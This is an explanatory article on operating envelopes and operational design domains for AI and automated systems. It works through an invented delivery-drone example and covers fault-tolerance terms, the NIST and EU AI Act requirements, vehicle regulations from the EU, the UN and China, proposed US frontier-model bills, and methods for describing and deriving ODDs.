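# Operating envelopes for AI systems: how testing and fault analysis set the limits of safe use

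## What an operating envelope is

The operating envelope of an AI system is the set of conditions, inputs, permitted actions and controls within which its developer claims, based on stated evidence, that it is safe to use. A camera system that detects pedestrians reliably at noon may miss them at dusk, and nobody can test it in every street, season and kind of weather. An engineer who calls it safe therefore has to specify where, when and under whose supervision it is safe. Some laws now require developers to state such limits.

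### From flight testing to driving automation

Engineers took the word "envelope" from aviation. An aircraft can fly safely only within a certain range of speeds and heights. Air pressure can break the structure if it flies too fast, the wings stall if it flies too slowly, and the air is too thin to fly in if it goes too high. *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023), by Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, describes how military test crews establish that range. Crews start in the "heart of the envelope", where they trust the design and their own calculations most. They taxi slowly, then quickly. The first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit of the landing pattern and a landing. They then move to more demanding conditions, one careful step at a time, until the aircraft has behaved safely at the limits of its design. The results become operating limits for ordinary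 pilots. Flight testers call this process envelope expansion, and it works because an aircraft that behaves well at one speed will usually behave much the same slightly faster.

Makers of automated cars adopted the idea under another name, the operational design domain (ODD). The US standards institute NIST credits the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research partnership of car makers, with first proposing it. In 2014 the engineering society SAE International published a vocabulary for driving automation, J3016, that mostly used "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as high-speed cruising. ODD became prominent in 2016, when the revised edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), made it the preferred term for many of the same uses. That edition defined an ODD as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation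 system" is "designed to function". One of its examples is a system that drives only inside a military base, only below 25 miles per hour and only in daylight. The wording most people quote today lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. It goes back at least to the 2018 edition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives as its source.

The term has since spread beyond cars. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies it to any AI-based system. ISO 34503, an international standard for road vehicles, sets rules for writing such conditions down. A narrow ODD is attractive partly because it makes a high degree of automation easier to achieve. *Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer, gives the examples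 of driverless underground trains and robots in safety cages, which need no human at the controls because so little can happen around them.

An ODD is a declaration, however. The manufacturer writes it, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, or AVSC, an industry group, notes that the business model can shape it as well as the technology. A company can write one before anybody has tested anything. An operating envelope is a larger claim, because it also covers inputs, permitted actions and supervision, and because it has to come with evidence. (NIST's own "operating envelope specification", from 2021, is something narrower: a structured description of the driving environment that supports calculations about how a vehicle will perform there.)

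### An invented example

A hypothetical delivery drone carries a downward-facing camera and a machine-learning model that detects people in the images. It lowers its parcel only when the model detects nobody on the ground below. The manufacturer declares four limits: altitude between 20 and 100 metres, daylight, no rain, and visibility above 2 kilometres.

*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance for the car industry from the University of York, describes two main sources of limits like these. Some come from what the sensors and their software can make out. Low, bright sun, for example, can blind a camera. Others come from what the machine can physically do, such as how quickly a car can stop on ice. The drone's ceiling is a sensing limit. A person 100 metres below the camera appears one-fifth as long in the picture as a person 20 metres below, and so covers one twenty-fifth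 as many pixels. The same geometry sets the floor, because the camera covers less ground as the drone descends. At 20 metres it covers one twenty-fifth of the ground it covers at 100, and below that, somebody could walk under the parcel from outside the frame with very little warning.

The four limits make up an ODD. To turn them into an operating envelope, the manufacturer also has to say which inputs count, what the detector's output may set off, and who supervises. For example, the manufacturer might accept only pictures from an undamaged camera with a clean lens, and let the output hold back or release the parcel but not choose a new drop point. Here, an operator on the ground supervises and can call the drone home. Hawkins asks developers to show that the machine operates safely inside the declared conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.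 If they cannot show that it is safe enough inside those conditions, they may have to narrow them.

### Declared, tested, safe and met in use

A phrase such as "safe in daylight" conflates four sets of conditions: those the manufacturer declared, those in which the system was tested, those in which it is in fact safe, and those in which it is used. Ideally, the declared conditions would include all those in which the system is used, the tests would cover all the declared conditions, and the system would be safe in all of them. Real products fall short of this in several ways, which require different fixes.

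| Mismatch | In the drone example | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|---|
| Met in use but not declared | A shower starts halfway through a delivery | The safety claim has stopped applying, and somebody or something has to notice |
| Declared but not tested | Snow covers the ground on a clear, dry day, and all the test flights took place in summer | Evidence is missing; the detector may work perfectly well |
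| Declared but not safe | In low winter sun the detector misses people standing in long shadows | The claim is false, and an operator who obeys every limit can still hurt someone |
| Safe but not declared | The detector works well in light drizzle, which the limits forbid | The manufacturer loses deliveries, and nobody is in danger |
| Tested but hardly ever met in use | Most test flights passed over open grass, and most customers live on housing estates | The test results look stronger than they are |

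The manufacturer knows which conditions it has declared, tested and flown in, but it can only infer the conditions in which the detector is safe. People write limits as a separate range for each condition, which together form a box, but the safe conditions need not form one. The detector might work at 100 metres at noon and at 30 metres near sunset, yet fail at 100 metres near sunset. Tests that varied one condition at a time from an easy starting point would miss that failure, and nobody can test every point in the box. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation either, so developers aim to cover the essential scenarios. People can still disagree about which scenarios are essential.

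A gap inside the declared conditions can also have more than one cause. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the model may fail to learn it because only a few training pictures show it. The model may also fail to learn a European sign because the engineers chose training settings that gave the best overall score but worked poorly for that sign. A driver couldn't tell the two European cases apart, because in both the car misses a sign it should recognise. More training pictures should help with the rare sign, but they may do little when the training settings are the cause.

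How often each condition occurs matters too. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, describes what can happen when a hospital uses a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital with a very different mix of patients. Statistical learning tends to reach a low average error by accepting more mistakes on rare cases, so the error rate climbs when those cases become common, even if every kind of patient appeared in the training data.

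### Faults, errors and failures

All of this assumes the system is working properly. But parts break and software has bugs, and a damaged drone is safe in fewer conditions than an intact one.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the terms engineers use to discuss how systems fail. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for a long time before an input activates it.

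Suppose that nobody in the drone's training pictures was lying down. That gap is a fault, and it stays dormant while everyone below is standing. When someone sunbathes on the lawn, the model computes a score too low to count as a person. That score is the error, and the detector's report of clear ground is its failure. The flight controller works as its programmers intended, but the false report is an external fault for it. The chain from fault to error to failure therefore repeats one level up, and the drone drops a parcel on the sunbather. The error does no harm if the next picture yields a high enough score before the drone releases anything.

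The envelope itself can contain a fault. Avižienis and colleagues count omissions in the description of the use environment as specification faults, and note that a service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users. The drone's four limits leave out snow, wind and the height of the sun. Hawkins warns that a condition missing from the ODD may be overlooked in all of the safety work, because engineers use the ODD to plan their tests and check their datasets.

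Fault tolerance is the ability to keep delivering acceptable service, or to stop safely, when faults occur. It works by detecting errors and recovering from them, and it covers only the faults that the designers assumed. Two identical flight computers protect the drone against a burnt-out chip, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently, but not against a programming mistake that both computers share and that the same input triggers every time.

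The right response to a fault depends on the system, and engineers use the names for the options inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that some engineers use "fail-operational" for a system that continues as normal, while others use it for one that keeps a core function running just long enough to reach a defined state. In their scheme, a fail-operational system keeps its full performance, a fail-degraded system keeps its function at reduced performance, and a fail-safe system stops performing the function and moves to a well-defined condition. All three must remain in a safe state, meaning one that poses no unreasonable risk.

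The label also depends on which system it describes. A detector that shuts itself off when its camera fails may count as fail-safe on a laboratory bench, but the same shutdown may not be safe for a drone flying 60 metres up. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a design in which a monitoring unit limits a faulty drone to a lower speed and sends it back to base, in effect giving it a smaller operating envelope for the return flight.

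Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain (ODD) and calls a remote operator, who steers it through. If the radio link fails halfway, the operator loses control and the automated system is in a place it wasn't designed for. Braking hard could cause a collision from behind. Brettin and colleagues propose drawing the ODD around the conditions in which the vehicle can still bring itself to an adequate low-risk stop after losing the link. On this view, the envelope has to end where the system can no longer recover from a likely fault, even if it performs well beyond that point when everything works.

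### Why limits are hard to state for a learned model

With conventional software, an engineer can write down what a program should do and check the program against that specification. Nobody has managed to write down how to recognize a person in an image, so developers train a model on labelled pictures instead. The data take the place of the specification, and the National Academies note that this specification will always be incomplete because no one can gather an example of every possible input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that in most cases engineers turn to machine learning because they could not specify the domain well. They must then draw a boundary for a system whose domain they could not specify well.

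Treating a system as safe on inputs between its training examples assumes that its behavior is smooth, meaning that an input between two examples gets a response between theirs. Flight testers assume something similar when they move from one speed to the next, but aerodynamics supports their assumption, and there is no comparable assurance for a neural network. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a model could pass any number of tests on bears in winter and still misclassify a bear in a summer meadow, which no tester would have considered an extreme condition.

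O'Connor, who wants AI developers to adopt envelope testing, accepts that the comparison with aircraft is imperfect. An AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, the same input can produce different outputs, and the envelope may keep changing if the system continues to learn. Expanding an envelope in steps also requires a variable that testers can change gradually, such as altitude or visibility. It is much less clear how they would move in small steps towards stranger clothing or more confusing shadows.

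The drone's manufacturer declares limits in terms of rain and altitude, but the model receives only pixels. Light drizzle may leave a picture unchanged, while a drop of water left on the lens by yesterday's shower can blur one on a dry day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* treats this mismatch as a general difficulty, since boundaries set for the whole system do not always match boundaries in the data. The National Academies also describe many of these settings as open worlds, in which a system will meet unfamiliar objects without leaving its declared conditions.

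A list of limits therefore deserves little trust without supporting evidence. That evidence can come from a precise description of the operating conditions and a measure of how fully the tests covered them, fault analysis, stress tests, mathematical proofs, failure statistics, monitoring during use, and the records of systems already in service.

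## What laws and risk frameworks require

Most governments started with broad principles and later wrote limits that an inspector could check. The UK's 2023 white paper on AI regulation set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, without a new law. The manufacturer of the delivery drone could not tell from these principles whether the drone may fly at dusk.

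### Turning principles into limits

Nearly every list of this kind includes accountability and security, and most include human oversight. Each of these three can add specific conditions to an operating envelope.

To make accountability clear, one named person at the drone company should approve the four declared limits and every later change to them, and the company should keep the evidence that person relied on. If the ceiling rises from 100 metres to 120, an investigator can then find out who agreed to it and which test flights supported it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, similarly requires each vehicle to log every failure, detected collision and emergency manoeuvre, with the date, the position, the time to the second and the software version in use. The version matters because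 an update can change the model while the written limits stay the same.

For security, the operating conditions must also include attackers. Test flights can estimate how often low sun blinds the drone's camera. But someone who finds a printed pattern that hides a person from the detector can use it on every flight, even at noon and at 50 metres. A low failure rate in ordinary use is little evidence of safety against such an attack, so the manufacturer has to state which attackers its safety claim covers. It might cover a stranger on the ground with a printed sheet, but not an employee who can alter the training pictures. *Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, requires providers of high-risk systems to guard, where appropriate, against both inputs designed to cause mistakes and tampering with training data or ready-made model components.

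When a system relies on human oversight, the operator is one of its operating conditions. If the drone releases its parcel three seconds after the detector reports clear ground, but the operator needs five seconds to look at the picture, spot a mistake and press the stop button, the operator can't prevent a mistaken release. To count as a safeguard, the operator needs training, a working radio link, few enough drones to watch, and a pause before release that is longer than their reaction time. An inspector can check all of these. If the link drops, the drone is outside its operating envelope, even in perfect weather.

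### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), is voluntary and applies to any sector. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Measure 2.6, which the compliance website myctrl.tools reproduces in *MEASURE-2.6*, is the item closest to an operating envelope. Under this item, organisations should demonstrate that a system is safe, that its remaining risk is within their tolerance, and that it "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits".

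NIST advises organisations to test an AI system under stress and beyond its known limitations. It also advises them to document the range of conditions in which they have tested the system and shown that it fails safely, and to try to widen that range over time.

This record would cover how the system fails as well as the conditions in which it works. In good light, the drone's detector finds people. In thick fog it misses them, but a visibility check stops the drone from dropping its parcel, so the failure is harmless. Near sunset it may also miss them, but the picture looks clear enough to pass the check, so the drone drops the parcel. The important boundary for safety is between the fog and the sunset conditions. A manufacturer that tested only for detection accuracy would not find it, because the detector fails in both.

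The framework leaves each organisation to set its own level of tolerable risk and choose its own method for finding a model's knowledge limits. It is also under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those topics is relevant to Measure 2.6, but NIST could still reword it.

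NIST has also begun a version for power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026), a concept note, gives examples of systems with features that would make them more trustworthy. One is a plant-monitoring system whose operators watch for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity". Another is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts human supervisors. A verified region of validity is stronger than an ODD because someone must have checked it, but the note does not explain how to do so. The note is an early invitation to contribute, in which NIST asks industry to report gaps in practical guidance.

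### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 makes similar aims legally binding for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. The Act leaves cars and drones mainly to vehicle and aviation law, so these duties would apply to the delivery drone only indirectly, though it can still illustrate what they would mean in practice.

The Act's limits start from a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider (the company that supplies it) has in mind, including the context and conditions. The provider's instructions, advertisements and sales statements all help to define that purpose. A promotional film of a parcel arriving at dusk could therefore undermine a manual's restriction to daylight use.

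Article 9 also requires the provider to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse outside the limits it has declared. A drone operator with forty late parcels will be tempted to fly through light rain, and the manufacturer could not respond only by citing the rule against it. Article 9 puts design changes first, then protective measures against the risks that remain, and then information and training. A rain sensor that keeps the drone on the ground would therefore come before a warning in the manual. Providers must also test against metrics and probability thresholds that they defined beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a pass mark to suit the results.

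Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A single accuracy figure can mislead, because it depends on the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of people around noon and 10% near sunset. If 95% of the people in the test pictures appear around noon, it misses just under 1% overall. A customer who makes many winter deliveries might have 40% of its encounters near sunset, and the detector would then miss 4.3%. Article 13 partly deals with this by requiring the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, but the buyer may not learn about the sunset problem if the provider didn't look for it.

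The law is looser on faults. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Because both provisions use "may", Article 15 does not itself require a fail-safe plan.

Article 14 sets more specific requirements for human supervision. The system's design must let supervisors understand its limits, stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and use a stop control that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Their authority depends on the deployer because the provider can't ensure that staff will keep their jobs if they stop the system.

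These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### Binding rules for vehicles

Vehicle law is much more precise about what a machine must do at the edge of its declared conditions. The EU's 2022 regulation covers fully automated vehicles that work in a set area or on a set route, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer chooses the operational design domain (ODD), but the vehicle must recognise its conditions, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road. It must detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate when it is about to leave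 the ODD. At the boundary it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in the safest place it can reach. It may set off again only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone.

Under the regulation, vehicles should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared during that manoeuvre. A vehicle braking at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. At that limit, the braking distance is about 24 metres from 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) and about 96 metres from 100 kilometres per hour, because doubling the speed quadruples the distance. To stop before entering a fog bank, the vehicle must recognise the fog from at least its braking distance away, plus the distance it travels while its software reacts. The conditions in which it may drive normally must therefore be narrower than those in which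 it can drive safely.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to state restrictions such as "no snow" in an operating manual, which the authority attaches to the approval certificate. The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparing the system with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the ODD. A shuttle that runs only in dry daylight therefore has to match human drivers in dry daylight, when they crash less than on icy nights, so a manufacturer can't make its system look good just by choosing easy conditions.

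The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first framework for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a blog post from the law firm Covington, explains how the framework's two parallel texts differ. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that approve vehicle types before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides how to put it into its own law.

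Regulation 185 is not in force yet. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do, and otherwise it takes effect when that period ends. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of about a month for it to take effect.

Both texts start from a description of the ODD. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the draft global text required this description to cover geographic limits, the type and condition of roads, speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users and traffic. The manufacturer then works out which situations could arise under those conditions, and regulators audit the analysis to see whether it covers everything reasonably foreseeable. The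 manufacturer also writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The text sets strict requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley points out that it sets no quantitative performance thresholds.

Draft guidance on the two texts, which the rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), distinguishes the ODD from the area of operation. When a company moves into a new city, the ODD may not need to change if the city falls within it and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. If the city's traffic laws or driving behaviour differ from those the system has been shown to handle, the manufacturer must amend the safety case.

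This is sensible, but a lot depends on how precisely the manufacturer described its operational design domain (ODD), because a vague description makes expansion easier on paper without making it safer. For example, "dry urban streets in daylight" fits both Phoenix and Naples, but few engineers would expect test results from one to hold in the other.

China has gone further than the UN texts. Its standard GB 44721-2026, published on 30 July 2026, makes a voluntary 2024 standard mandatory. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes it as a legally binding minimum level of safety for market access. The standard covers Level 3 systems, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which must reach a safe state without a person's help. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types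 a year later.

The standard specifies what a Level 3 car must do if the person fails to take over. The car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside, or at least within its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate the system without restarting the vehicle. IGARR's *China* (2026), which described the standard before its final publication, reports that it also sets out methods for checking compliance, including a safety case assessment and conformity tests. At a UN meeting in January, China's representative said the national rules build on the global draft with more detailed provisions.

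### Limiting a use or limiting a release

These rules all limit how somebody may use a system, but the main proposals in the US Congress on frontier models (the most advanced AI models) mostly govern whether and how a company may develop or release them.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports on new models and report incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company that built it. The July version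 would also have stopped states from passing new laws on some of these subjects.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws. It also described Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That last power resembles envelope expansion in flight testing. None of the three proposals was law on 4 December 2026.

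Vietnam followed the European approach in its Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk ones, including human oversight and an assessment of whether they comply with the rules.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK principles | Guidance for existing regulators | Use, through each regulator's own rules |
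| NIST framework | Voluntary, under revision | Use, where an organisation adopts it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Use for the intended purpose |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with later amendments | Use of a vehicle inside its ODD |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period runs to the end of January 2027 | Use of a vehicle inside its ODD |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted; countries must write it into their own law | Use of a vehicle inside its ODD |
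| China's GB 44721-2026 | Published; applies from July 2027 | Use of a vehicle inside its ODD |
| Vietnam's AI law | In force | Use, according to risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | Development and release of a model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Release of a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Development of a model, and harm from its actions |

Limits on release and limits on use cover different dangers. If the drone company bought a language model to plan its routes, official approval of the model's release would not show that it plans safe routes over housing estates. A height limit on the drone would not restrict what other customers do with the same model. A release rule is most useful where the danger would be much the same whoever used the model, or where nobody could enforce limits on its use after release.

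### The complaint that the rules omit the method

One complaint about these texts is that they set out what a manufacturer should show but not how to show it. Neither NIST's framework nor the AI Act specifies how many test flights the drone's manufacturer needs near sunset, how many of the people below should be lying down, or how many misses are too many. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and directs the European Commission to encourage other bodies to develop ways of measuring it.

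The new UN rules have the same gap, and their drafters intended part of it. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Other parts of the gap seem less deliberate. In September 2026 the UK submitted a paper on inconsistencies in Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement.

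The EU's 2022 regulation sets many numerical requirements, but it is vaguest about the learned parts of the system, where manufacturers most need help. Its figures include a braking rate, the accuracy of the clock, and a limit of 6 kilometres per hour when driving a driverless vehicle manually for maintenance. They mostly concern speed, braking and record-keeping, which engineers have long known how to measure. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria for the risk of the whole system, and a footnote gives one death per ten million hours of operation only as an indication. The performance requirements contain no figure for how often the software may miss a pedestrian.

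Regulators have good reasons to leave methods to technical standards and guidance. Designs change quickly. Japan has asked the UN group to consider driving systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, and a law that required separate tests of perception and planning would suit such a system poorly. A fixed public test also gives manufacturers an incentive to build for the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions, using software that recognised the laboratory procedure. And a flexible text can work under different legal systems, although it fits US law poorly. Sidley notes that federal vehicle safety standards have to be specific and objective, and expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

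The EU already has guidance that supplements its 2022 regulation. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) includes an addendum on the ODD and testing for type approval. Other guidance from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, covers how to generate driving scenarios and set safety targets. Revising such guidance is much faster than amending a law.

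This approach works only if the standards arrive on time and the assessors are good. Delays to the technical standards for the AI Act were one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Under Regulation 185, each authority will judge safety cases without shared numerical thresholds, and other countries will recognise its approvals. A manufacturer could therefore seek approval from the least demanding authority, and drivers in every participating country would depend on that authority's judgement.

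Article 9 of the AI Act is a reasonable compromise. The provider chooses its own metrics and thresholds but must set them before testing. An inspector can then check whether the provider followed its plan, and ask why it thought the plan was good enough, without prescribing one test for every product. This would suit the drone, because its manufacturer knows much better than legislators which shadows cause errors in its camera system.

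The UN guidance meant to help vehicle manufacturers and authorities interpret Regulation 185 is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date. Unless enough governments object, the regulation itself will take effect about two months earlier, so the first applicants may have to write their safety cases before governments have agreed on how to interpret the rules.

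## Describing the operating conditions and measuring test coverage

An inspector can compare a manufacturer's tests with its operational design domain (ODD) only if the ODD is precise. If the ODD is "dry urban streets in daylight", for example, it is unclear whether a test in drizzle near dusk falls within it. Standards bodies have written rules for describing ODDs more precisely, and researchers have started to measure how much of an ODD a set of tests covers.

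### Attributes, values and exclusions

The international rules for describing the operating conditions of automated vehicles are in ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which builds on an earlier British specification, PAS 1883. Khastgir (2020) wrote the first edition of PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) describes the current edition as a guide to applying the ISO standard.

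Both standards sort conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed features such as roads, junctions and buildings. Environmental conditions include weather, light and radio connections, and dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. Each group is divided into narrower attributes until they can be measured. Rain, for instance, is measured in millimetres per hour. Khastgir suggests calling it light below 2.5, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50, with two heavier bands above that.

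The writer also has to state the period and area over which the rainfall rate is averaged. Ten minutes of rain at 12 millimetres per hour is heavy, but if the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is 2 millimetres per hour, which counts as light. A vehicle could drive through rain too heavy for its ODD while the weather service reported an hourly average within the limit.

Under PAS 1883, a writer who permits a broad attribute must also comply with all the narrower attributes under it. For example, permitting rain without stating a limit means accepting cloudbursts too.

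The permitted value of one attribute often depends on another. Khastgir's example is a vehicle that may travel at 70 miles per hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. A checklist with one row per attribute can't easily express such a rule, so PAS 1883 also shows an ODD written as sentences, one of which forbids motorways during rainfall. In April 2026, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that the UN's vehicle experts recognise dependencies between particular values as well as between attributes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* goes further and argues that tree-like structures are too limited for a complex ODD.

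The conditions an ODD excludes matter as much as those it permits. PAS 1883 reproduces the ODD for a trial of driverless vehicles at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The ODD allowed wind up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 millimetres per hour and moderate snowfall, but not icy or flooded surfaces, potholes or loose ground. Snow can fall on frozen ground, so somebody had to check the surface as well as the weather.

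BSI's *Future flight systems operational design domain taxonomy specification* covers automated and remotely piloted aircraft in a similar way. In this style, the delivery drone's "daylight" might become "more than 2,000 lux", the figure PAS 1883 uses for daytime. Its manufacturer could add a dependency requiring the sun to be at least 15 degrees above the horizon when the drone flies above 60 metres. That would exclude the combination of height and low sun in which the detector might fail, without grounding the drone every winter afternoon.

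*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) criticizes engineers, including ISO's, for misusing the phrase "ODD taxonomy". It argues that a list of attributes describes surroundings in general, whereas an operational design domain (ODD) belongs to one vehicle and changes whenever that vehicle's sensors do. If a drone gets a better camera, the manufacturer can keep its list of attributes but has to justify the limits again.

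### Aviation's separate domain for the learned component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the system as a whole, where car engineers would say "ODD", and reserves "ODD" for the conditions under which the learned component must work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) explains that the component's ODD needs finer detail, including how often each value occurs, because engineers use it to choose and check training and test data.

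The drone's altitude limits would belong to its operational domain. The detector's ODD might instead specify that a person is between 20 and 100 pixels long, with limits on brightness and blur. The conversion from altitude to pixels follows from geometry. Nobody has a comparable formula for converting rainfall rate to blur, and EASA does not prescribe a method for this step.

EASA's guidance on these topics began as a concept paper and is only now becoming regulation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

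An industry committee run jointly by SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, has worked on machine learning since 2019 and is writing a companion standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed it as under development.

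### Deriving an ODD from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development, before anyone has much experience with the system. They can set sensible ranges for single attributes but find it much harder to say which values belong together, especially when weather is involved. In January 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposed deriving the ODD from recorded data. Their paper, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treats each record as a point. For the drone, one point might be the altitude, sun height and visibility at a single moment.

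The method centres a bell-shaped curve on every point. The curve has a height of 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. To score a new condition *x*, the program reads off the height *α*ᵢ of each of the *N* curves there and combines them:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*_N(*x*))

If two records are near enough to give 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest are too far away to matter, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers use records they held back to set the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of future ordinary records, such as 10%, should fall outside the ODD. If they also have records of conditions they know lie outside the ODD, the program narrows the nearby curves until those conditions score below a cap.

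The researchers tested the method on cases where they already knew the right answer. In some tests, they used artificial shapes and compared the method with a convex hull, the boundary a rubber band would make around all the points. On a banana-shaped domain, the overlap between the true and estimated regions was 78% of their combined area for the method and 34% for the hull, which filled in the hollow of the banana.

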